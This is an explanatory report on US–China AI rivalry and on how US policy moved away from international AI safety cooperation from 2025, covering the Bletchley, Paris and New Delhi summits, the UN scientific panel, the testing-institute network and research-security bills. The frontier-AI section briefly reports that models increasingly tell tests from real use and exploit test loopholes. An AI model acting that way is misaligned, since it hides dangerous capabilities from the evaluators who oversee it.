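# US–China competition over AI and the US retreat from international cooperation on AI safety

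## The two rivals and what they had agreed before 2025

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, and both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. The two countries also face some of the same dangers from it, and in 2023 and 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States joined China in a handful of texts that acknowledged this. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has opposed or left several international efforts on AI safety and tightened limits on scientific work with China, though it also opened direct talks with Beijing in 2026. The effect of this retreat depends partly on how much cooperation existed before 2025.

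### Frontier AI and harms that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The models that qualify change every few months, so promises governments made about frontier AI in 2023 now apply to systems that did not exist then.

AI safety research aims to measure and reduce the harm that AI systems can do through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A researcher might check whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, design safeguards that make it refuse, or look for signs that it behaves well only when it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in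 the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

Many of the harms AI causes, such as biased hiring, stay inside one country, where courts and regulators can deal with them. Others cross borders, because an AI agent (a model that can act through software as well as answer questions) can break into a hospital's network on another continent about as easily as one nearby. AI companies' own security analyses, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. Misuse can also begin with a legal release. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall them, and someone abroad can strip out the safeguards. Loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is the most speculative of these dangers. If it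 happened, the system could reach other countries through computer networks, regardless of who made the original mistake.

The United States could regulate every American laboratory well and still be harmed by an error at a Chinese one, and China is in the same position. This is the basic case for cooperation, though it doesn't settle what form cooperation should take.

### What "cooperation" and "race" can mean

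People who argue about cooperating with China often mean different activities. The most limited is exchanging information, as when one government tells the other about an accident, a policy or a test result. The sender chooses what to share, so it reveals little, and the receiver has to accept much of the information without verifying it. Joint research requires sharing more, because scientists from both countries work on the same problem, see each other's methods and data, and gain know-how from each other.

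Shared testing standards are agreements on how to measure a danger, so that a result from a laboratory in Shanghai means the same thing in Washington. Governments can adopt them without showing each other their models or promising to act on the results. Binding limits are promises not to build, release or use certain systems. Their usefulness depends largely on how well each side can check that the other is keeping them, which arms-control specialists call verification.

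A government can sensibly want one form of cooperation and refuse another. Much of the debate over US policy goes wrong by treating an argument about one form as an argument about another. For example, the objection that joint research leaks know-how doesn't apply to a hotline for accidents. Showing that a hotline would be useful also doesn't justify a treaty.

In an AI race, each side speeds up because it fears that the other will get there first. The competitors may be companies seeking market share, and the danger is that they all cut testing short. An arms race is an AI race between states over military or strategic power. The distinction matters because a government can slow a race among its own companies by law, but no higher authority can impose limits on two rival states. In practice the two overlap, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an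 army's.

Diplomats distinguish official dialogue between governments (track 1) from unofficial dialogue (track 2), in which scientists and former officials can speak more freely because they have no authority to commit anyone. The record that follows is all official and shows what the two governments were willing to endorse.

### From Bletchley to the renewed science agreement

The United States and China both attended the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A photograph in BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley Declaration* (2023) shows Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, listening to a speech by Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Both countries, along with 26 others and the European Union, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*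 (2023), which the UK government published.

The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". This is strong language for a text that both Washington and Beijing endorsed, and neither can now easily claim that it never recognised the problem.

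The governments' commitments were much weaker than their diagnosis of the risks. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They also agreed to develop their "respective" policies, while recognising that national approaches might differ, and encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. No court or other government could enforce these commitments. The most durable product was the *International AI Safety Report*, which the summit governments initiated. It provides a shared assessment of the evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations.

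Later that month Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts from the two countries should talk about the risks of advanced AI. The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Officials from both countries' technology and economic agencies also took part.

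Each government then published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China asked for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Those restrictions included export controls on advanced chips, in force since October 2022. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and adds that observers had expected none.

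In Geneva, the two governments only exchanged information, and not much of it. American officials wanted to discuss AI risk on its own, while Chinese officials wanted to discuss it together with what the United States was denying them. That difference has outlasted the Biden administration.

The two governments cooperated more at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build and use AI. It adopted both without a vote. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, the American resolution had 123 co-sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140.

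Support on that scale was possible because the texts required so little. A legal note for the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy…* (2024), describes the American resolution as a set of goals and principles that creates no rules and starts no treaty process. Binding agreements on AI were possible at the time. The same note records that the Council of Europe adopted the first one in May 2024, which obliges its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both UN resolutions also left out military uses. The United States had drafted a separate non-binding declaration on those and was gathering support for it, with 54 countries already behind it.

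The United States co-sponsored China's General Assembly resolution on AI, but the two countries meant different things by its wording. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day it was adopted, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

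Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, less than two weeks after Trump won the US election. There they made the two countries' most specific joint statement on AI before 2025. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in an *On-the-Record Press Gaggle* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

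According to the American readout, the leaders also agreed to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The Chinese Foreign Ministry included both points in a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). China's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), came out a few hours earlier and omits them, which could wrongly suggest that Beijing had rejected them.

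The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not AI in early-warning systems or in the advice that reaches a president minutes before he decides. The leaders did not define "human control", so a human who only approves a machine's recommendation might still count as being in control, and they provided no means of checking it. It is also hard to imagine a government announcing the opposite policy. Still, the statement put a limit on military AI into both countries' public positions for the first time, and later negotiators could build on it.

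Four days after Lima, the United States launched a more practical form of cooperation, without China. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In San Francisco on 20 November 2024, the US departments of Commerce and State convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the American institute in the chair. The founding fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International…*, lists four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

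The members had already run one joint test. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the US company Meta, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucinations", where a model invents things that are not in the material it has been given. The exercise did not cover weapons or loss of control. Its useful finding was that small differences in how the teams ran the tests could change the results. If friendly institutes testing the same model have this problem, American and Chinese officials have little reason to rely on each other's safety scores without an agreed method.

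In the same fact sheet, NIST announced a US government taskforce on AI and national security, intended partly to keep adversaries from misusing American innovation. The Biden administration treated testing alongside allies and guarding against rivals as parts of one policy.

The last agreement of the period dates from 1979. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January that year, weeks after their countries had established diplomatic relations. It is an umbrella agreement for scientific work between the two governments. The Congressional Research Service estimates in *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) that it has about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024 after two six-month extensions. On 13 December the governments signed a protocol renewing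 it for five years from the date of the lapse, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

The United States and China narrowed their science and technology agreement when they renewed it. The State Department said that the new version covers only basic research and does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies, which include AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article for the Chinese state weekly *Beijing Review*, likewise wrote that the agreement covers climate, oceanography, geology and the collection of influenza and air-quality data, but not AI. One could argue that a joint study of how to test models for danger does not "develop" AI, but few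 officials in either capital would want to base a project on that argument.

*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy for the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three main changes in the new text, all requested by the United States. The agreement now applies explicitly to work between governments, whereas China had read the old one as encouraging universities to cooperate too. Under the new text, neither side should arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or bar them from leaving. An annex calls for openness and reciprocity in sharing data. Seligsohn and Kennedy defend the agreement, citing earlier joint work such as a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine.

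Critics of the agreement also have evidence. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement, which China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the renewal "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration" (McKenzie 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*).

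By January 2025 the United States and China had held one official meeting on AI risk and endorsed several non-binding texts. They had run no joint tests and accepted no binding limit on any AI system, and their main agreement on scientific cooperation now excluded AI. The chip controls, by contrast, had the force of law. Almost all the practical work on AI safety that the United States did with other governments was with its allies. The cooperation with China that Trump inherited consisted mostly of the non-binding texts, and the larger efforts he could abandon were the summits, the network of institutes and the UN process.

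## What the United States has left, opposed or kept since 2025

The Trump administration has refused to back some texts, voted against a UN panel's members and changed the role of its own safety institute. But it has not formally left the summits, the network of institutes or the UN process, and American officials still attend most of the meetings. The extent of the retreat and the value of what the United States gave up differ from one forum to the next.

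### From the Paris summit to the AI Action Plan

The first US refusal came three weeks after Trump took office, when the United States did not sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. France hosted the summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the declaration. China was among them, but Britain was not.

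The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals only with civil uses of AI. Its signatories said they wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, but also open, inclusive and environmentally sustainable. They took on no binding obligations, so the US refusal to sign did not block any specific action.

Reuters reported from the summit that the United States gave no immediate reason. CSIS writes that the Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. A British government spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

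The US refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than it first appears, because a government that cared a great deal about dangerous AI could also reasonably have refused. Britain, which founded the summit series, declined to sign partly because it wanted more on security.

Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence of what the administration thought. He told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He also said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* put above its transcript.

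Most of his complaints were about Europe. He attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned the audience that working with authoritarian regimes would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025).

Vance said that America wanted to "partner with all of you", under international rules that help AI develop, and that concerns about safety had not gone "out the window", so he did not reject international cooperation or safety work altogether. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the same summit that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*.

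In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which did most of the practical work, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had for too long used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had no power to regulate anyone, and it tested models by agreement with the companies that made them.

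CAISI keeps much of the old work under the task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center remains part of NIST. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department did not mention loss of control, but the wording does not forbid CAISI from studying it.

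Other tasks reflect the rivalry with China. CAISI assesses adversaries' AI systems for risks such as backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence, and it tracks international competition in AI. The department also wants it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

CAISI's jobs can conflict. It works with the European Union on common ways of testing models, but it is also instructed to resist the kind of regulation that Vance had just criticised the EU for. European officials therefore have some reason to ask which job a US proposal on standards is meant to serve.

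America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, sets out the White House's wider international policy. It recommends selling American chips, models and software to allies as a package, enforcing export controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in the bodies that write AI rules. It accuses many international efforts, including some at the UN and the G7, of promoting burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It still recommends that American diplomats use their position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation, and it doesn't propose leaving them.

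### The UN panel and the Safety Report

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects, and the dialogue is a forum where governments discuss policy. The United States let the resolution pass by consensus.

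American diplomats broke consensus that day on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. They demanded a vote and cast the only one against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American statement on the AI resolution.

The administration hardened its approach to international organisations in January 2026, when Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 of them. Several do scientific work. The best known of these is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments much as the new UN panel assesses research on AI. The list also included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences. It left out the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency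 that works on technical standards, and included no organisation set up specifically to deal with AI. The order therefore had little direct effect on AI safety, but it is evidence of how the administration regards international scientific bodies in general.

The United States then declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, released in early February. About 30 countries and international organisations supported it, including China, Britain and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but not endorsed the final version. The first report, published in January 2025, listed the US Commerce Department among its backers.

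The administration gave no public reason for refusing to endorse the report. Officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have stopped endorsing international documents of this kind. Opposition to regulation does not easily explain the refusal, since the report recommends no specific policies. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report runs to 220 pages, draws on contributions from 100 experts and covers dangers from deepfakes to new biological weapons.

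The practical loss was small, since the report was still published and US officials can read it. The political loss was larger because the report had been one of the few accounts of the evidence that both the US and Chinese governments backed. After February 2026, the United States no longer backed it, though China did.

Nine days after the report came out, the United States openly opposed the UN panel. The General Assembly met on 12 February to appoint the 40 experts Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended, and the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

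The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), the delegate, US mission counselor Lauren Lovelace, also said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence and was concerned that the panel had not been selected transparently.

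The charge of overreach fits the Dialogue better than the panel, because governments use the Dialogue to discuss policy, which can lead to rules. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report. It has no authority over any government or company.

On transparency, Guterres said that the experts came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own office for digital technology. In that statement he identified the reviewers but not their reasons for preferring one candidate to another. The British delegate, who supported the panel, also urged its members to be more open by publishing their rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

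The fear of authoritarian influence is hard to reconcile with the panel's membership. Two of its 40 members are American (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer) and two are Chinese (Song Haitao and Wang Jian), and all 40 serve in a personal capacity. Chinese scientists may be less free than American ones to contradict their government, but two members out of 40 cannot write the report by themselves.

The vote isolated the United States more than it hurt the panel, whose members began their three-year terms the same day. No major American ally sided with the United States. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, but said it supported the panel. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined the EU's statement welcoming the appointments. However, 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote, so the result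 was less close to unanimous than it looks.

China voted for the panel but did not put safety first. Its delegate asked the experts to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue".

### New Delhi, Geneva and Shenzhen

A week after the UN vote, governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. Bengio had told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from it, though he thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. This time the United States endorsed the closing declaration, as did China and dozens of other countries. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, so endorsing it committed countries to little. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI altogether.

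The United States refused the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi one, but its view of international rules was the same on both occasions. This makes it hard to measure the US retreat by signatures.

On 6 and 7 July 2026 the United States took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a forum it had called an overreach. All 193 UN member states had seats. In a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the American participation as "working level". Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about the adoption of AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

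The scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel said that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, and that reliable ways of controlling the agents are not keeping pace. It also estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

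Those figures show why the American position matters even though the forum can function without American approval. If the country with three quarters of that computing power ignores the panel's findings, the other members can make only limited use of them. Participants in a Brookings discussion later that month agreed that US engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

Still, the Dialogue has weaknesses unrelated to US policy. Some of the same participants found the Geneva discussions abstract, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Greater American support would not have given the Dialogue the power to limit AI development.

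Trump himself gave the bluntest statement of the policy on 19 November 2026, at a summit in Shenzhen chaired by Xi. The summit was held by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." SI stands for "super intelligence", his term for AI. He added that the United States would not allow such regulation or control.

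In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had "bad elements" which needed very careful management. He did not explain who should manage them. Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* led with the warning, while most other outlets led with the opposition to regulation.

His opposition to "anything to control" AI was probably aimed at rules that an international body could impose on American companies. Taken literally, it would also rule out his own government's safeguards and some of what it was discussing with Beijing. He did not name any body or treaty, so it is unclear whether he would consider, for example, a voluntary testing standard "globalist".

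Xi's public position was nearly the opposite. In a July speech in Shanghai, he had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for a "symphony of international cooperation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

### What continued

The most important thing the United States has kept, at least for safety research, is its place in the network of safety institutes, which China has never joined. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, a leading role that the American institute had held at the start. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still lists the United States among the ten members.

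The Network works on how to test AI models properly. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out what the members agreed in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also test models in different languages, because safeguards that work in one language may fail in another.

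The members did not settle how much to publish about tests for dangerous abilities, since a detailed description of a test could help someone reproduce the ability. They also did not agree on how to evaluate whole AI systems, meaning a model plus the software and tools around it. The lack of an agreed method matters more every year as companies release more agents.

All this is cooperation on shared testing standards. The Network doesn't bind its members, so an administration that dislikes international rules can easily stay in it. It also directly addresses the problem that the members' first joint test exposed.

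CAISI has also continued to work with its British counterpart. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that the two bodies had tested their models and safeguards and found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. This cooperation gets much less attention than a summit declaration but probably does more for safety, because it changes products people use.

At home, CAISI has more access to frontier models than its predecessor, which had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Its future role is less certain. Tanner and colleagues point out that an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and only consults NIST. They could not tell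 whether this arrangement would feed CAISI's evaluations or run separately.

The United States remained active in the G7 group of large advanced democracies. At Évian in France in June 2026, the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that supports age-appropriate AI systems. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. But they did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which companies report how they manage AI risks, even though officials had updated its reporting framework a month earlier. The G7 still cooperates on AI, but it puts less emphasis on the risks of frontier models than the scheme's supporters would like.

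The United States also joined a non-binding initiative on AI that leaders adopted at the 2025 APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. It could do so because the text regulated nothing. Trump had flown home, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, stood in for him (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). Xi used the meeting to promote a new world organisation for AI cooperation, probably based in Shanghai. Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) contrasts this with Washington's rejection of efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

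The administration has also formed its own group, Pax Silica, for countries that want secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. On 15 November, four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

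The administration is willing to work with other countries, as it does through Pax Silica, but that cooperation concerns supply and security against rivals. Pax Silica does not replace a forum for studying how AI systems fail, and it excludes China by design.

### Other democracies and the word "safety"

Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name before the United States did, renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the Network's name change in December as part of the same trend. The summits also dropped the word, going from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi.

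Names are weak evidence of what governments do. The British institute, for example, kept testing frontier models under its new name. But other evidence also suggests that priorities have changed. The European Union, which has the most ambitious AI law of any democracy, has postponed the law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Before the Geneva Dialogue, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety as the top priority, but governments were the only group to put capacity-building first.

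Some of the decline in international work on AI safety would therefore probably have happened under any US president. But the Trump administration, unlike the governments of other large democracies, openly opposes UN involvement, and it refused to endorse a scientific report that most US allies supported.

The table sets the American and Chinese positions side by side.

| Forum | US position | Chinese position | Date |
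|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit | Did not sign the declaration | Signed | February 2025 |
| UN resolution creating the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Let it pass by consensus | Joined the consensus | August 2025 |
| APEC summit, Gyeongju | Joined a non-binding AI initiative | Joined it and proposed a world AI organisation | November 2025 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Remained a member as Britain became coordinator | Not a member | December 2025 |
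| Second International AI Safety Report | Commented on drafts but did not back the final text | Backed it | February 2026 |
| UN vote on the panel's members | Voted against | Voted in favour and asked for a focus on capacity-building | 12 February 2026 |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit | Endorsed the declaration but rejected global governance of AI | Endorsed the declaration | February 2026 |
| G7 summit, Évian | Took part as a member | Not a member | June 2026 |
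| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | Took part at working level | Supports a leading UN role in governing AI | July 2026 |
| APEC summit, Shenzhen | Opposed "any form of globalist regulation" | Chaired the summit, having called in July for wider AI cooperation | 19 November 2026 |

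## US limits on scientific work with China and on foreign access to AI models

Universities and companies do most AI safety research, so a rule on grants or visas can affect it more than a refusal to sign a summit declaration. Since 2025, the United States has tightened several such rules in the name of research security, which means stopping foreign governments from exploiting openly funded research. Most attach conditions to federal money. An American professor may still write a paper with a colleague in Beijing, but she may have to do it without the grants that pay for her students and computers.

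### Open science and the NASA exception

US policy has long been to keep basic science open by default. NSDD-189, a 1985 Reagan administration directive that is still in force, leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish.

Export law follows the same principle, as Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States (a "deemed export"). But technology that arises from fundamental research is exempt. An American team can share it with Chinese colleagues if the team intends to publish and has not accepted limits on doing so.

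This condition is poorly suited to AI safety research. A team that finds a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a weapon has good reason not to publish the details. If it withholds them, it may lose the exemption and need an export licence to discuss them with a Chinese partner. The law therefore protects joint work least when the findings are most dangerous, though a security official might consider that appropriate.

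Space was an early exception to US openness to scientific work with China. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can go ahead if Congress specifically authorises the work, or if the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. The amendment also covers Kratsios's office at the White House, so it could complicate any joint AI project with China that the office runs.

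The Wolf Amendment doesn't cover multilateral meetings, but officials have sometimes applied it as if it did. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese scientists away from an astronomy conference in California, then reversed the decision after Wolf told the agency it had misread his law. University lawyers also have an incentive to be cautious, because wrongly allowing a project can harm a university far more than wrongly refusing one.

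### The SAFE Research Act

In 2025 Moolenaar, the House committee chairman who had attacked the renewal of the science agreement, proposed a much wider restriction, the SAFE Research Act. It would have applied to every federal agency that funds outside research. He attached it to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets Pentagon policy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have barred agencies from funding a university scientist in any technical field if the scientist, or a research collaborator, was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". The ban covered affiliations in the five years before the application, but exempted past ties that ended within 90 days of the act becoming law.

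The act defined "affiliation" as "any affiliation, partnership, agreement, other research or teaching relationship" or similar transaction. This definition was circular and set no minimum. The act explicitly counted a visiting professorship as an affiliation, and it might also have covered a single joint paper.

A hostile foreign entity had to be based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also had to appear on any of twelve US government lists, take part in a foreign talent recruitment programme, or be subject to its government's "jurisdiction or influence" while supporting activities such as surveillance, weapons development or work on critical technologies. Every organisation in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, and American officials treat AI as a critical technology, so a Beijing laboratory that studied only model safety could have counted as a hostile foreign entity.

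The rule on collaborators widened the ban further. It covered anyone connected with an institution in those countries who had done research, published or shared a grant with the scientist in the past five years, or who had ever been the scientist's student or postdoc. A professor could have lost her eligibility because a former doctoral student had gone home to work at a listed university. The 90-day exemption would hardly have helped her, since she could not end her former student's employment.

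For five years after the grant, a scientist would also have needed written permission from a senior official to share unpublished results or "expertise" from the project with a hostile foreign entity. Security researchers normally warn a developer privately before they publish a flaw in its product. If an American team had used a federal grant to find a dangerous flaw in a Chinese company's model, and the company met the definition of a hostile foreign entity, the team would have had to ask an assistant secretary before warning it.

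The House passed the defence bill, which included the act, on 10 September 2025. Moolenaar's committee had investigated Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners and joint institutes tied to the Chinese military. Moolenaar said that American universities "should never be a pipeline" for the Communist Party's military ambitions (Zhang, 2025, *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties*).

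The Association of American Universities and a similar association for public universities asked Congress to strike the act. They wrote that it would cover any agreement with any university in China. That somewhat overstates the text, but the act's tests were so broad that few campus lawyers would have risked arguing that a Chinese university fell outside them. The associations also cited Defense Department guidance, updated a month before the vote, in which the department said that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh" any security gained from controlling it. They argued that cutting ties would keep the United States from following research in fields where China is already ahead.

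AAP and STM (2025), which represent American and international scholarly publishers, also objected. They told the armed services committees that they shared the goal of protecting research but that the act would weaken American leadership in research. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions Congress had written into law in 2022. The Asian American Scholar Forum warned that a vague definition would invite biased enforcement, especially against scientists of Chinese descent.

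Opponents could also point to an example of research the country might lose. Days before the vote, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities had published an analysis of 8,575 tumours that identified new targets for treatment. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) reported that the act would bar such work. It is less clear that the act would bar the institute's own staff from it than university scientists, because the grant ban covered awards to people at universities.

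The Senate had passed its defence bill without the act, and negotiators left the act out of the final text in December. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) credited the omission to a campaign that included a letter from more than 750 scholars. The House approved the compromise bill by 312 to 112 on 10 December, according to AAMC's *House Passes NDAA Conference Agreement*.

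### A narrower ban and a longer list

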